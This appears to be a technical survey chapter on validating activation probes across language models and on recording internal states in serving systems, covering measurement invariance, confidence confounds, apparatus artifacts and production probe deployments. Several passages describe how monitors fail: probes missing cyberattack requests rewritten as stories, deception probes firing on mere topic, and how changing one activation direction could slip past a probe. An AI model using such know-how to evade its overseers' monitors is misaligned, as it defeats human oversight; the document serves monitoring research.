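Measurement invariance is the condition that an instrument relates to the measured property in the same way in every group. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. If X is the reading, ξ the true level of the property and g the group, the instrument is invariant when

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of readings. Once an auditor knows how much of the property is present, knowing which group the reading came from should tell her nothing more about it. With probes, the groups are models, and each text run through a model supplies one set of readings.

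To test this, psychologists usually assume a straight-line relation for each item i of a questionnaire:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading λ is how much the reading rises when the property rises by one unit, the intercept α is the reading when the property is at zero, and ε is noise. For internal measurements, the items could be several probes for one property, trained on different layers or datasets. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) describes the three levels of invariance that researchers commonly test. Each level adds a requirement to the one before and has a counterpart for probes.

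| Level | What has to match | Meaning for probes in two models | What becomes comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items respond to which property | The same probes respond to the same property | The general structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | Loadings as well | The same increase in the property raises the score equally | How strongly the property relates to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | The same level of the property gives the same average score | Average levels |

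Researchers first fit the equation with separate loadings and intercepts for each group. They then require the loadings to be equal (the metric test), then the intercepts as well (the scalar test), and check how much worse the equation fits the data each time. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy* (2025), for example, accepted a restriction if each of three fit indices changed by no more than 0.01. The crowdworker questionnaire, which asks people why they do paid online tasks, passed the metric test but not the full scalar test. Its scores can therefore show how motivation relates to other things in different groups, but a difference in average scores may not reflect a difference in motivation.

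Meredith's definition is stricter than scalar invariance because the whole distribution has to match, including the noise. A difference in noise can change how often an alarm goes off falsely. Suppose harmless texts score 0.5 on average in two models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. If the scores are normally distributed, an alarm set at 0.8 goes off for about 0.1% of harmless texts in the first model and 6.7% in the second.

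### One threshold, two models

Suppose a property has a true level t between 0 and 1, and a probe's score is t in model A and 0.3 + 0.5t in model B.

| True level t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score in model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If texts with t above 0.7 are harmful, the AUROC is 100% in both models, because each model's scores rank every harmful text above every harmless one. But an alarm set at a score of 0.8 goes off at t = 0.8 or above in model A and only at t = 1.0 in model B. In model B, it misses a harmful text with t = 0.9, which scores 0.75. At low values of t, model B gives higher scores than model A for the same t, so comparing average scores can also mislead. If t averages 0.2 in model A and 0 in model B, the average score is 0.2 in model A and 0.3 in model B.

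Lowering model B's alarm to 0.7 would solve the problem, but the auditor can only work that out if she knows the 0.3 and the 0.5. To estimate them, she needs texts for which she knows t in both models. Finding such texts is easy if the property belongs to the text, such as whether it is in French, because t is then the same for every model. It is much harder if the property belongs to the model, such as whether it is about to deceive the user, because two models may differ in that on the same prompt, and the difference may be what she wants to measure.

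She can't separate the two explanations with a single probe. The average score is α + λ × (average t), so a higher average in one model could come from a difference in α, λ or average t. Standardising each model's scores to the same mean and spread removes differences in α and λ, but it also removes any real difference in how often the models deceive. Using several probes helps somewhat. If three of four probes score 0.1 higher in model B and the fourth scores 0.5 higher, the fourth has probably shifted for a reason specific to that probe, but a shift common to all four would still look like a real difference.

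The AUROCs from the transfer experiments can't establish metric or scalar invariance, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. They are also weak evidence for configural invariance, because a probe can separate two groups of texts by tracking something that only correlates with the intended property.

### Is the probe reading confidence?

One such companion is the model's confidence in its output, which anyone with access to the output probabilities can measure without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much a linear probe adds to confidence in detecting tokens that a model would predict badly. Carmichael measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any token, and prediction error as the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

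The loss tends to be low when confidence is high, so a probe that reads only confidence will still correlate with the loss. Partial correlation measures what remains once confidence is accounted for:

1. Replace the probe's scores, the losses and the confidence values with their ranks. Do the same for the lengths of the activations, which Carmichael also controlled for.
2. Predict the probe's ranks from the ranks of confidence and length by linear regression, and keep the errors of this prediction.
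3. Do the same for the ranks of the losses.
4. Correlate the two sets of errors.

With only one control variable c, this is equivalent to

ρ(x, y | c) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xc ρ_yc) / √((1 − ρ_xc²)(1 − ρ_yc²))

For example, suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss and at −0.6 with confidence, and the loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence. The product of the last two is 0.42, so we would expect most of the 0.5 from confidence alone. The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for confidence, is 0.08/0.571, or 0.14.

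In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 43.8%. Across 14 models from six families, they removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the raw correlation, with an average of 60.3%. (An earlier version of the preprint, from April 2026, gave an average of 57.7% over 13 models.) Adding the entropy of the output as a third control lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.211. A small neural network that predicted the loss from confidence and activation length did not remove the remaining correlation, so a curved relation with confidence doesn't fully explain it.

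These controls test whether the probe adds anything to what a monitor can already learn from the output. They can't show whether the model represents its own uncertainty. Confidence is computed from the activations, so if the activations encode that the model is likely to be wrong and this lowers its confidence, the controls remove that part of the signal too. The discarded 60% may include the part that the model uses.

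Carmichael added a stricter control by training a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. This control leaves only the information in a middle layer that the network could not recover from the last layer. Models differed greatly on both tests.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width | Correlation after controlling for confidence | After the stricter control |
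|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 2,048 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 3,072 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
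| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

The signal nearly vanished in two of the eight Pythia sizes and in the two larger Llama models. Using more flexible probes or probing other layers didn't recover it. In Pythia-1.4B it was present early in training, at 0.314 after 1,000 steps, and mostly disappeared later while the model kept getting better at predicting text. An auditor who validates an error probe on an early version of a model therefore can't assume that the probe will work on later versions.

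The last two rows matter most for comparing models. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same shape, and anchored probes for trivia answers transferred well between models of these two families. A probe for errors could transfer just as well and have a similar raw score in both models, yet reflect mostly confidence in Llama and something beyond confidence in Mistral. AUROC wouldn't reveal this failure at the configural level.

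The same two rows are also evidence against the claim in the preprint's title. If models of the same shape can differ this much, architecture alone doesn't determine the result, and Carmichael accepts that the training recipe changes which configurations lose the signal. Within Pythia, where the recipe is nearly constant, the two low-scoring sizes are the only ones with 24 layers and the only ones with 16 heads, so nobody can tell which of these matters, if either does. A version of Pythia-1.4B retrained on a deduplicated copy of the data also scored low, at 0.100. Carmichael reports a permutation test with p = 0.036, because this pair gives the largest gap of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes. But the two lowest scorers always give the largest gap, so the test is informative only if he had singled out the configuration before seeing the scores.

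The probe's practical benefit is also smaller than it first appears. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens in GPT-2, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors. A monitor that flagged tokens at random in place of the probe would reach 13.0%, because it would flag some tokens that the confidence monitor did not. On question-answering tasks the probe's share was mostly between 10.9% and 13.4%, but Carmichael did not compute the random baseline there. For fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was 50% to 57%. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters.

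### How much is there to find?

Two probe scores can also differ because one test is easier. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score anyone could get from some simple part or description of the input, such as which letters occur in it. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. For a numerical property T and simple information O, the floor is

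floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

This is the share of T's variance that O can explain. The ceiling is the same formula with the full input in place of O. No probe on the activations can beat the ceiling, at least when the network has no other source of information. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the corrected score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

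Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.80, and probes on two models score 0.70 and 0.65. The scores differ by only 0.05, but the first probe covers half the distance from floor to ceiling and the second covers a quarter.

If two models process the same texts and the property belongs to the text, they have the same floor and ceiling, so the correction changes the size of the difference between the models but not their order. The correction can change the order when the property depends on the model. For example, a probe may predict whether a model's own answer will be right. The two models make different mistakes, and one model's mistakes may be much easier to predict from the wording of the question.

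Garg tested the correction on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies of one effect, as in a medical meta-analysis. Each model received every study's estimate and sampling variance, and had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies, which depends on this variation between studies. The floor is what the sampling variances alone can explain. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise dominated.

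| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe on the largest model | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The new data contained less information for the model's internal representation to capture, and the representation captured about the same share of it as before. The data therefore had not damaged the representation, even though the raw score fell by more than a third and the model's own prediction error rose at least twelvefold.

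Probe scores can't show that one model has inferred more than another when a simple baseline already does about as well as any probe could. A classifier that counts letters can tell French from English almost perfectly, so a probe for language can barely do better. Nobody can tell a user's age from a one-word prompt, so a probe for age can't do better than the baseline either.

Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing studies of transformers, using the text or, for a board game, the moves.

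| Probe | Floor | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36, for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models |
| Othello board, squares labelled black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, squares labelled mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
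| Age, gender, education and status of the user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The truth probe passes this test easily, as do the probes for world and US coordinates, which recover 63% to 77% of the headroom. The probes for user attributes might only be picking up words in the conversations, which were written to reveal those attributes. But a high floor only makes this test inconclusive, so the model may still have the information.

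The two Othello rows come from probes on a small transformer trained on the moves of the game. A linear probe trained to label discs by colour does worse than a simple record of who placed each disc, even though that record ignores later colour changes, but one trained with the labels "mine" and "theirs" is almost perfect. The result therefore depends on whether the researcher's labels match how the network represents the board. If one model tracked colours and another tracked players, using the same labels for both would make one of them appear not to represent the board.

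For the language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1 because the true ceiling is unknown, which makes the recovered share look smaller. Underestimating the floor makes it look larger, and a better text classifier could raise any of these floors. Garg, too, is an independent researcher working alone, and the cleanest test uses transformers with fewer than 800,000 parameters.

### Readings that come from the apparatus

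Sometimes the method of measurement produces the result. Vera Zúñiga (2026) gives an unusually frank example in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*. The probe, which is an experimental procedure rather than a trained classifier, arranges about 96 tokens in a ring. A language model repeatedly replaces each token, seeing only a few neighbouring tokens, so after the start it reads only its own output.

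When Vera Zúñiga lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, the ring suddenly froze. In Pythia-410M, newline tokens took over between temperatures of 0.434 and 0.439. The change looked like a phase transition, similar to water turning to ice, and for four months Zúñiga treated such readings as facts about language models. Adding one beginning-of-text token to the start of the input was later found to cut the most common token's share of the ring from 74.4% to 24.1%, even though the model's weights were the same.

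The proposed test changes the model while the apparatus stays fixed, then changes the apparatus while the model stays fixed, to see which change affects the reading. It gave quite different results for two quantities from the ring. The first is a growth rate, which measures how fast the number of differing tokens increases between two copies of the ring that start with one differing token and use the same random numbers. The second is the most common token's share of the ring once it has settled.

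| Comparison of ten models | Growth rate | Commonest token's share |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across models | 0.051 | 0.923 |
| Agreement between seeds on the ranking of models | 0.030 | 0.848 |
| Settings in which models differ more than seeds do | 2 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The growth rate can't be used to rank models, because changing the temperature and the number of visible neighbours moves it between 0.122 and 0.804, a much larger effect than changing the model has. It does track the training of a single model. In Pythia-410M it rose from −0.02 at step 256 to 0.19 at step 1,000 with the same measurement setup. A measurement can therefore follow one model over time without being suitable for comparing two models, so validating it on a single model is not enough.

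Vera Zúñiga concludes that the freezing belongs to the apparatus, but the results are less tidy than that. GPT-2 medium did not freeze under similar conditions, and its commonest token held only 14.7% of the ring. The freezing seems to need both this apparatus and a model that falls back on newlines when it has little context. Mixed cases like this are probably common, and a hypothetical probe for deception shows why they matter:

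| Average probe score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt template | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Second prompt template | 0.50 | 0.70 |

An auditor would report that model A is more deceptive if she used only the first template, and the opposite if she used only the second. For an ordinary probe, the apparatus includes the template, the layer, the token position, the training texts and the type of classifier, and any of these could affect different models differently. Carmichael's error probe, for instance, scored 0.255 on Qwen 2.5 7B when he trained it on Wikipedia text and −0.029 when he trained it on general web text.

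The scoring rule can also mislead. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes an attempt to reproduce a method for translating activations into vocabulary words. The method seemed to perform best at 7 of 11 layers after the researchers kept only the largest values. But its top choice for every prompt was one of the same nine filler tokens, which came from a few activation coordinates in GPT-2 that are extremely large whatever the text. The researchers also warn that a method can score well on rankings by favouring common tokens such as commas.

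Statistics software can itself produce a spurious correlation. Vera Zúñiga once obtained a correlation of 0.829 from a quantity that was exactly zero in all 24 measurements. The ranking function had broken ties by position in the list, so the correlation was with the order in which the training checkpoints were listed.

Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights can catch some of these problems. Sühr and colleagues give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those from trained networks, which had looked convincing.

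### Information that is readable but not used

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the property is readable from the activations. The network may not use that information. Carmichael and Garg both state this limit for their own methods.

Two models can give identical readings but use different parts of their activations. Suppose each activation contains two numbers, a and b. On ordinary texts, both are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Model A refuses when a is above 0.5, and model B refuses when b is above 0.5. A probe on b has an AUROC of 100% in both models, and both refuse the same requests. To find the difference, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting b to 0 while each model processes a harmful request. Model B then complies, while model A still refuses.

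For monitoring, readable information can be enough. It may even be better if the model doesn't use it, because someone who manipulates model A into complying only needs to change a, and the probe on b would still raise the alarm. But claims that two models decide in the same way, or that a reading reflects the model's own state and not just the topic of the text, need evidence from interventions. Carmichael cites a study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected strategic deception with AUROCs of 96% to 99.9%, although their probe sometimes fired on text that was merely about deception.

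Interventions can also mislead. A large push can move activations far outside the range seen in normal use, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. If the push has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing it, so a model may still use a concept even if pushing along the probe's direction has only a weak effect.

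The size and even the sign of an effect can also depend on the state a model is already in. When Vera Zúñiga disabled an early group of attention layers in the fully trained model, the share of runs in which a single changed token spread through the ring fell from 97.7% to 18.1%. Disabling any one of several further layers then raised the share. In an earlier version of the same model, the share was 58.1% with only the first group disabled. Disabling one further layer lowered it to 39.7% and disabling another raised it to 78.1%, though both had raised it in the final version. The extra damage seemed to move the result towards the middle from wherever it started. If this happens more widely, the same intervention could have opposite effects in two models because they start from different points.

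Interventions could still help put the two models' scores on a common scale. In the alarm example, an auditor could increase the property in both models and note the score at which each begins to refuse. If model A begins at 0.8 and model B at 0.7, that is some evidence that the two scores represent the same level of the property. This assumes that refusal depends on the property in the same way in both models, which replaces an assumption about the probe with one about behaviour, but behaviour is at least easier to check.

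### A probe labelled "distress"

Readings with psychological names are especially easy to misinterpret because the names were developed to describe people. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn against dismissing psychological organisation because a system isn't biological, and against inferring an inner life from fluent behaviour. Similar scores in a person and a model aren't enough to show whether the model has either. For example, people often average near the middle of a five-point personality test. A language model that answers "strongly agree" to every question can do the same, because some questions are worded in reverse. If half are, the model scores 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work that found such patterns in models trained to follow instructions.

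Suppose researchers train a probe on one model to separate stories about distressed characters from stories about calm ones, and it transfers to a second model with an AUROC of 95%. This wouldn't be enough to show that both models have an internal state of distress, because a word counter might reach 90% on the same stories by detecting words like "sob" and "tremble". The researchers would also need to test the probe on texts whose wording doesn't match the emotion, such as a calm account of a funeral, and check that the score doesn't just rise when the text is unusual and the model is less confident about the next word.

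The more basic question, at the configural level, is whether the probe detects the character's distress, the user's, or something about the model's own situation. The researchers could train a separate probe for each and see which ones rise together. If all three rise together in the first model, but the probe for the user's distress doesn't rise with the other two in the second, a single "distress" score doesn't describe the same thing in both. It makes sense to ask whether a score of 0.8 is equally high in each model only if the patterns match.

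Suppose the researchers then add the direction to the activations and both models start writing in a desperate tone. This would show that the models use the direction when they write. It wouldn't justify the label, because a direction that only controls the style of the text would have the same effect. To test whether the direction controls more than style, the researchers would have to predict effects beyond tone and then look for them, such as a change in which tasks the models choose when all the options are described in neutral words.

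## How can internal states be recorded without disturbing the model?

The equipment that records activations can change a reading before anyone has trained a probe. Developers often call their recording systems non-invasive, which can mean that the model's outputs stay the same, that the model runs about as fast as before, or that nobody has changed its weights or training. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Steering, for example, leaves the weights alone and takes very little time, but people use it to change the output.

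The easiest thing to verify is that recording left the weights unchanged. An auditor can compute a checksum of the weights (a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit does) before and after recording. Whether recording affects training depends on how the recordings are used later. If a developer uses probe scores to choose training data for the next version, the recordings don't change the current model but do influence the next one, which may learn to score well on the probe without behaving any better.

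To test whether recording slows the system, the auditor measures three things with recording on and then off: the delay before the first token, the time for each later token, and the largest number of requests the graphics processor (GPU) can handle at once. She should repeat the measurements at several levels of load, because a system that keeps up with two users may fall behind with two hundred.

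The obvious way to test whether recording changes a model's outputs is to run the same prompts with and without it and compare the text. Both runs should use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so that random sampling doesn't cause differences. Even then, two runs without recording can produce different text.

### Telling a disturbance from a rounding error

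Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

GPU programs called kernels add numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they process together, and the order can change the last digit of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens when run alone and in a batch. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can swap their ranking, and the model then continues from a different text. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Thinking Machines Lab that calls varying server load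 the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The results differed between combinations when the calculations used 16-bit numbers, but hardly at all when they used 32-bit numbers.

The auditor therefore needs to know how often the text changes without recording. If two ordinary runs differ on 3% of prompts, and a recorded run also differs from an ordinary one on 3%, she has no sign of a disturbance. If the recorded run differs on 8%, she probably has one. A stricter test removes the background variation by fixing the hardware and using kernels whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size. She can then compare the output probabilities bit by bit, which also detects changes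 too small to alter which token is chosen. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these batch-independent kernels to SGLang, a program for running models.

Recording can change the rounding too. Fast kernels often combine several operations and may keep intermediate values at 32 bits. Copying one out forces the kernel to stop and write it to memory, usually at 16 bits, and the next operation may then start from the rounded value. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. With 16-bit numbers, copying the queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention weights, changed the output, while copying values from the feed-forward blocks left it identical to the last bit. With 32-bit numbers, copying from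 any location they could reach left the output identical.

### From hooks to serving engines

Researchers usually record activations with hooks. In PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, a hook is a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes, and receives that part's input or output. These hooks can't reach values inside a part. TransformerLens, a research library that Nanda and Bloom released in 2022, rebuilds the transformer in its own code with hooks at many internal points. NNsight, another library, lets a researcher trace internal values as the original model runs. Both libraries are convenient for experiments but slow.

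Companies run their models on serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which answer many users at once. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how these engines' optimisations interfere with recording. One is continuous batching, which mixes tokens from different requests into a single table at every step, so a recorder has to track which row belongs to which request. Another is the CUDA graph, a sequence of GPU operations that the engine captures once, with fixed sizes and memory addresses, and then replays without involving the CPU. Ordinary hooks run on the CPU, so they never fire during a replay.

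Turning CUDA graphs off would make hooks work but slow the model down. The alternative is to copy activations as part of the graph. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that does this in vLLM and writes the current step number next to each copied activation. If the number is wrong, the system stops the request and returns a fixed refusal. Without this check, a monitor could keep scoring an old activation still in memory. The system in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also copies inside the graph by default, and the paper describes the slowdown as small.

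Attention weights are harder to record because most engines never store them. For a token whose scores against the earlier tokens are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight on token c is

weight on c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

FlashAttention, the standard kernel, processes the earlier tokens in blocks. It keeps a running total of the denominator, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the scores before the full denominator is known. Blum and colleagues modified the kernel to keep any score whose exponential is at least a fraction τ of the running total. Since the total can only grow, a weight below τ at this point can't end up above it. After the last block, the kernel computes the exact weights and drops those that have fallen below τ.

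The resulting list contains only the large weights. If τ is 0.01 and a token spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 others, each weight is 0.001 and the list is empty, although attention entropy is at its maximum. An auditor who needs the entropy could instead save the queries and keys and recompute the weights later, as Ko and colleagues do for selected heads. She should then repeat the output test, since queries and keys were the values that caused a change in Qwen3-0.6B.

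Engines also save work by reusing results for prompts that begin with the same text. They don't recompute the residual stream for the reused tokens, so there is nothing to record for those tokens. A probe that averaged over the available prompt tokens could therefore score the same prompt differently depending on earlier users' prompts. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* avoids this by reading the prompt at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

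### DMI-Lib

In their May 2026 preprint, Yu and colleagues present DMI-Lib, a recording system that works with vLLM and with Hugging Face's software for running models. It copies an activation within the GPU first and moves it elsewhere later:

1. A copying operation inside the CUDA graph writes the activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model carries on.
2. The GPU posts a short note with the copy's location and length.
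3. A separate program on the main processor finds the note and moves the data to main memory while the GPU continues computing.
4. The program adds the request, layer and token range, and sends the record to a database.

The reserved area is a ring buffer, so new data overwrites old data that the program has already collected. Yu and colleagues tested how much this design matters by removing it. They measured one step of reading a prompt and one step of writing a token with Qwen3-1.7B.

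| Recording method | Extra time, reading a prompt | Extra time, writing a token |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib without the GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Without the buffer, nearly all the extra time came from slower computation rather than from moving data, because the model could no longer replay its CUDA graph.

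On complete conversations with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, DMI-Lib added an average overhead of 1.9% when it recorded layer outputs and final scores. The best alternative, a hand-written generation loop, added 29.1%, and NNsight added 39.1%. With seven recording points in each layer, average overhead was 3.6% for DMI-Lib, 46.9% for PyTorch hooks and 62.3% for NNsight.

In live serving, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The test's comparisons with other systems are less informative. An earlier version of vLLM Hook made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, but that version copied data synchronously and prevented graph replay, which version 1 avoids. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine took 9.3 milliseconds per token on the smallest model with its debugging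 option on, compared with 4.5 for vLLM without recording. That gap includes both the time added by recording and any difference in speed between the two engines.

The low overheads also depend on how much is recorded. When the model only processed prompts, which produces activations fastest, a small set of recording points added 13% to 32% to the running time. With all 325 points switched on, including attention weights, the model took seven to eight times as long. The link between the GPU and main memory was full, and a larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. DMI-Lib can either make the model wait or skip some requests. In one test, skipping reduced the extra time from 692% to 56%.

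Most of these tests wrote to a database held in memory. In a separate test, writing to disk added 4.9% to DMI-Lib's own running time. The results come from the system's developers and cover only transformers, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

### A quarter of a megabyte per token

At two bytes per number, recording Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream (width 4,096) after each of its 32 layers takes

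32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token

or about 262 GB per million tokens. A GPU that read prompts at 20,000 tokens per second would fill 19 terabytes an hour.

| Record | Bytes per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 262,144 | 262 GB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8,192 | 8.2 GB |
| Distances to 300 anchors | 600 | 0.6 GB |
| The token's number in the vocabulary | 4 | 4 MB |
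| One probe score | 2 | 2 MB |

Attention weights take even more space. With 32 heads per layer and 1,000 earlier tokens, a single token has about a million weights, which take 2 MB. The recurrent state of an SSM can be even larger. If each of 64 layers kept a state of 5,120 by 16 numbers, saving the states for one token would take 10.5 MB, 40 times as much as the transformer's residual stream. An auditor could save the state only at the end of a text, since it summarises the preceding tokens, but would miss any information the model had already discarded.

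Storing anchor distances takes about 437 times less space than storing the full residual stream, because only the angles to the reference texts are kept. Computing them at every token takes some 39 million multiplications, roughly half a percent of the model's own computation. However, the discarded information cannot be recovered, so a later probe can use only what the distances preserve and cannot determine which layer a signal came from.

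A developer can store the tokens and the exact version of the model, then run the text through again to recover the activations, apart from rounding differences. This takes less storage than saving every activation, but more computation. It doesn't work for an alarm that has to go off while the model is still writing, or for an auditor who will lose access to the model.

Recording a random 1% of requests reduces the volume a hundredfold and still gives good estimates of averages, but it is a poor way to find rare events. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, a 1% sample will contain one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Skipping requests under load is worse than random sampling because the records underrepresent busy periods. One of DMI-Lib's settings drops the newest requests in a batch first, which could also distort the sample.

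### Probes that run in place

A probe can run inside the serving system and save only its score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

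The probes read one layer near the middle of the model and have to turn the activations of a whole prompt into one score. Averaging is the simplest way. For a linear probe, the average score equals the score of the average activation, so a developer could store one average vector per prompt and still compute the same score. But a short passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead gives a score of 5.

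Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of combining the tokens on prompts of this length, after setting the alarm thresholds on short ones.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
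| Attention probe, highest single token | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Using only the highest-scoring token has the opposite problem, because a long prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and any of them can trigger a false alarm. Storing only one average per text therefore limits which probes can work later.

An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. This sounds as though it needs to keep every activation, but it can update its average as tokens arrive. If the new token has value v and weight score s, and Z is the sum of exp(s) over all tokens so far, including the new one, then

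new average = old average + (exp(s)/Z) × (v − old average)

Each attention head has to store only the average and log Z, and the system can discard the activation immediately. The ten-token version also needs the values from the last few tokens.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash read each prompt. Its overall error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, using a weighted average that penalises false alarms on everyday requests most. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's scores were least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the uncertainty is wide. When attackers rewrote their requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

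Kramár and colleagues needed stored activations, not just scores, to develop the probe. They saved activations from one layer on disk, trained 100 versions of each design from different random starting points, and used an automated search to try about 2,500 more designs. They contrast this with a project at Anthropic that used probes on many layers and recomputed the activations during training, because storing them would have taken too much space. A developer who runs a probe in place and keeps only its scores also can't find out later why it raised a false alarm, or test the same traffic for a property nobody had thought of. The developer could save full activations whenever the probe fires, and also for a small random sample of other requests to estimate how much it misses.

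### Named concepts as telemetry

Chen (2026), in *Lingtai*, proposes a summary that needs no trained probe. It is a form of telemetry, meaning measurements that a system records automatically as it runs. The method, from an October 2026 preprint, extracts concept names from a collection of code or mathematics problems, runs each name through the model, and saves the residual stream at the name's last token as an anchor cᵢ. For each token the model writes, it compares the activation h at the same layer with every anchor:

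kᵢ = exp(−(2 − 2 cos(h, cᵢ)))

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.37 if their cosine is 0.5 and 0.14 if they are at right angles. With 161 anchors for code, the measurement added 0.7% to the time per token on one model and 1.6% on another, and did not change the generated tokens. These timings don't cover the set of 1,552 anchors for mathematics.

Chen found that the variance of k across the anchors tends to be higher when the model is less certain about the next token. The rank correlation with output entropy was between 0.24 and 0.44 in four combinations of model and task. In the combination Chen examined most closely, it was 0.30, compared with 0.01 for random anchors. But the variance of the raw activation had a stronger correlation, 0.38, so the named anchors make the signal easier to label but not stronger.

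The similarities at each token were spread almost evenly over the anchors, as if about 160 of the 161 were equally active. An observer therefore can't use the labels to read off what the model was working on, which would be possible if a few concepts dominated. Chen accordingly describes the anchors as a frame of reference and doesn't claim that they separate the model's concepts.

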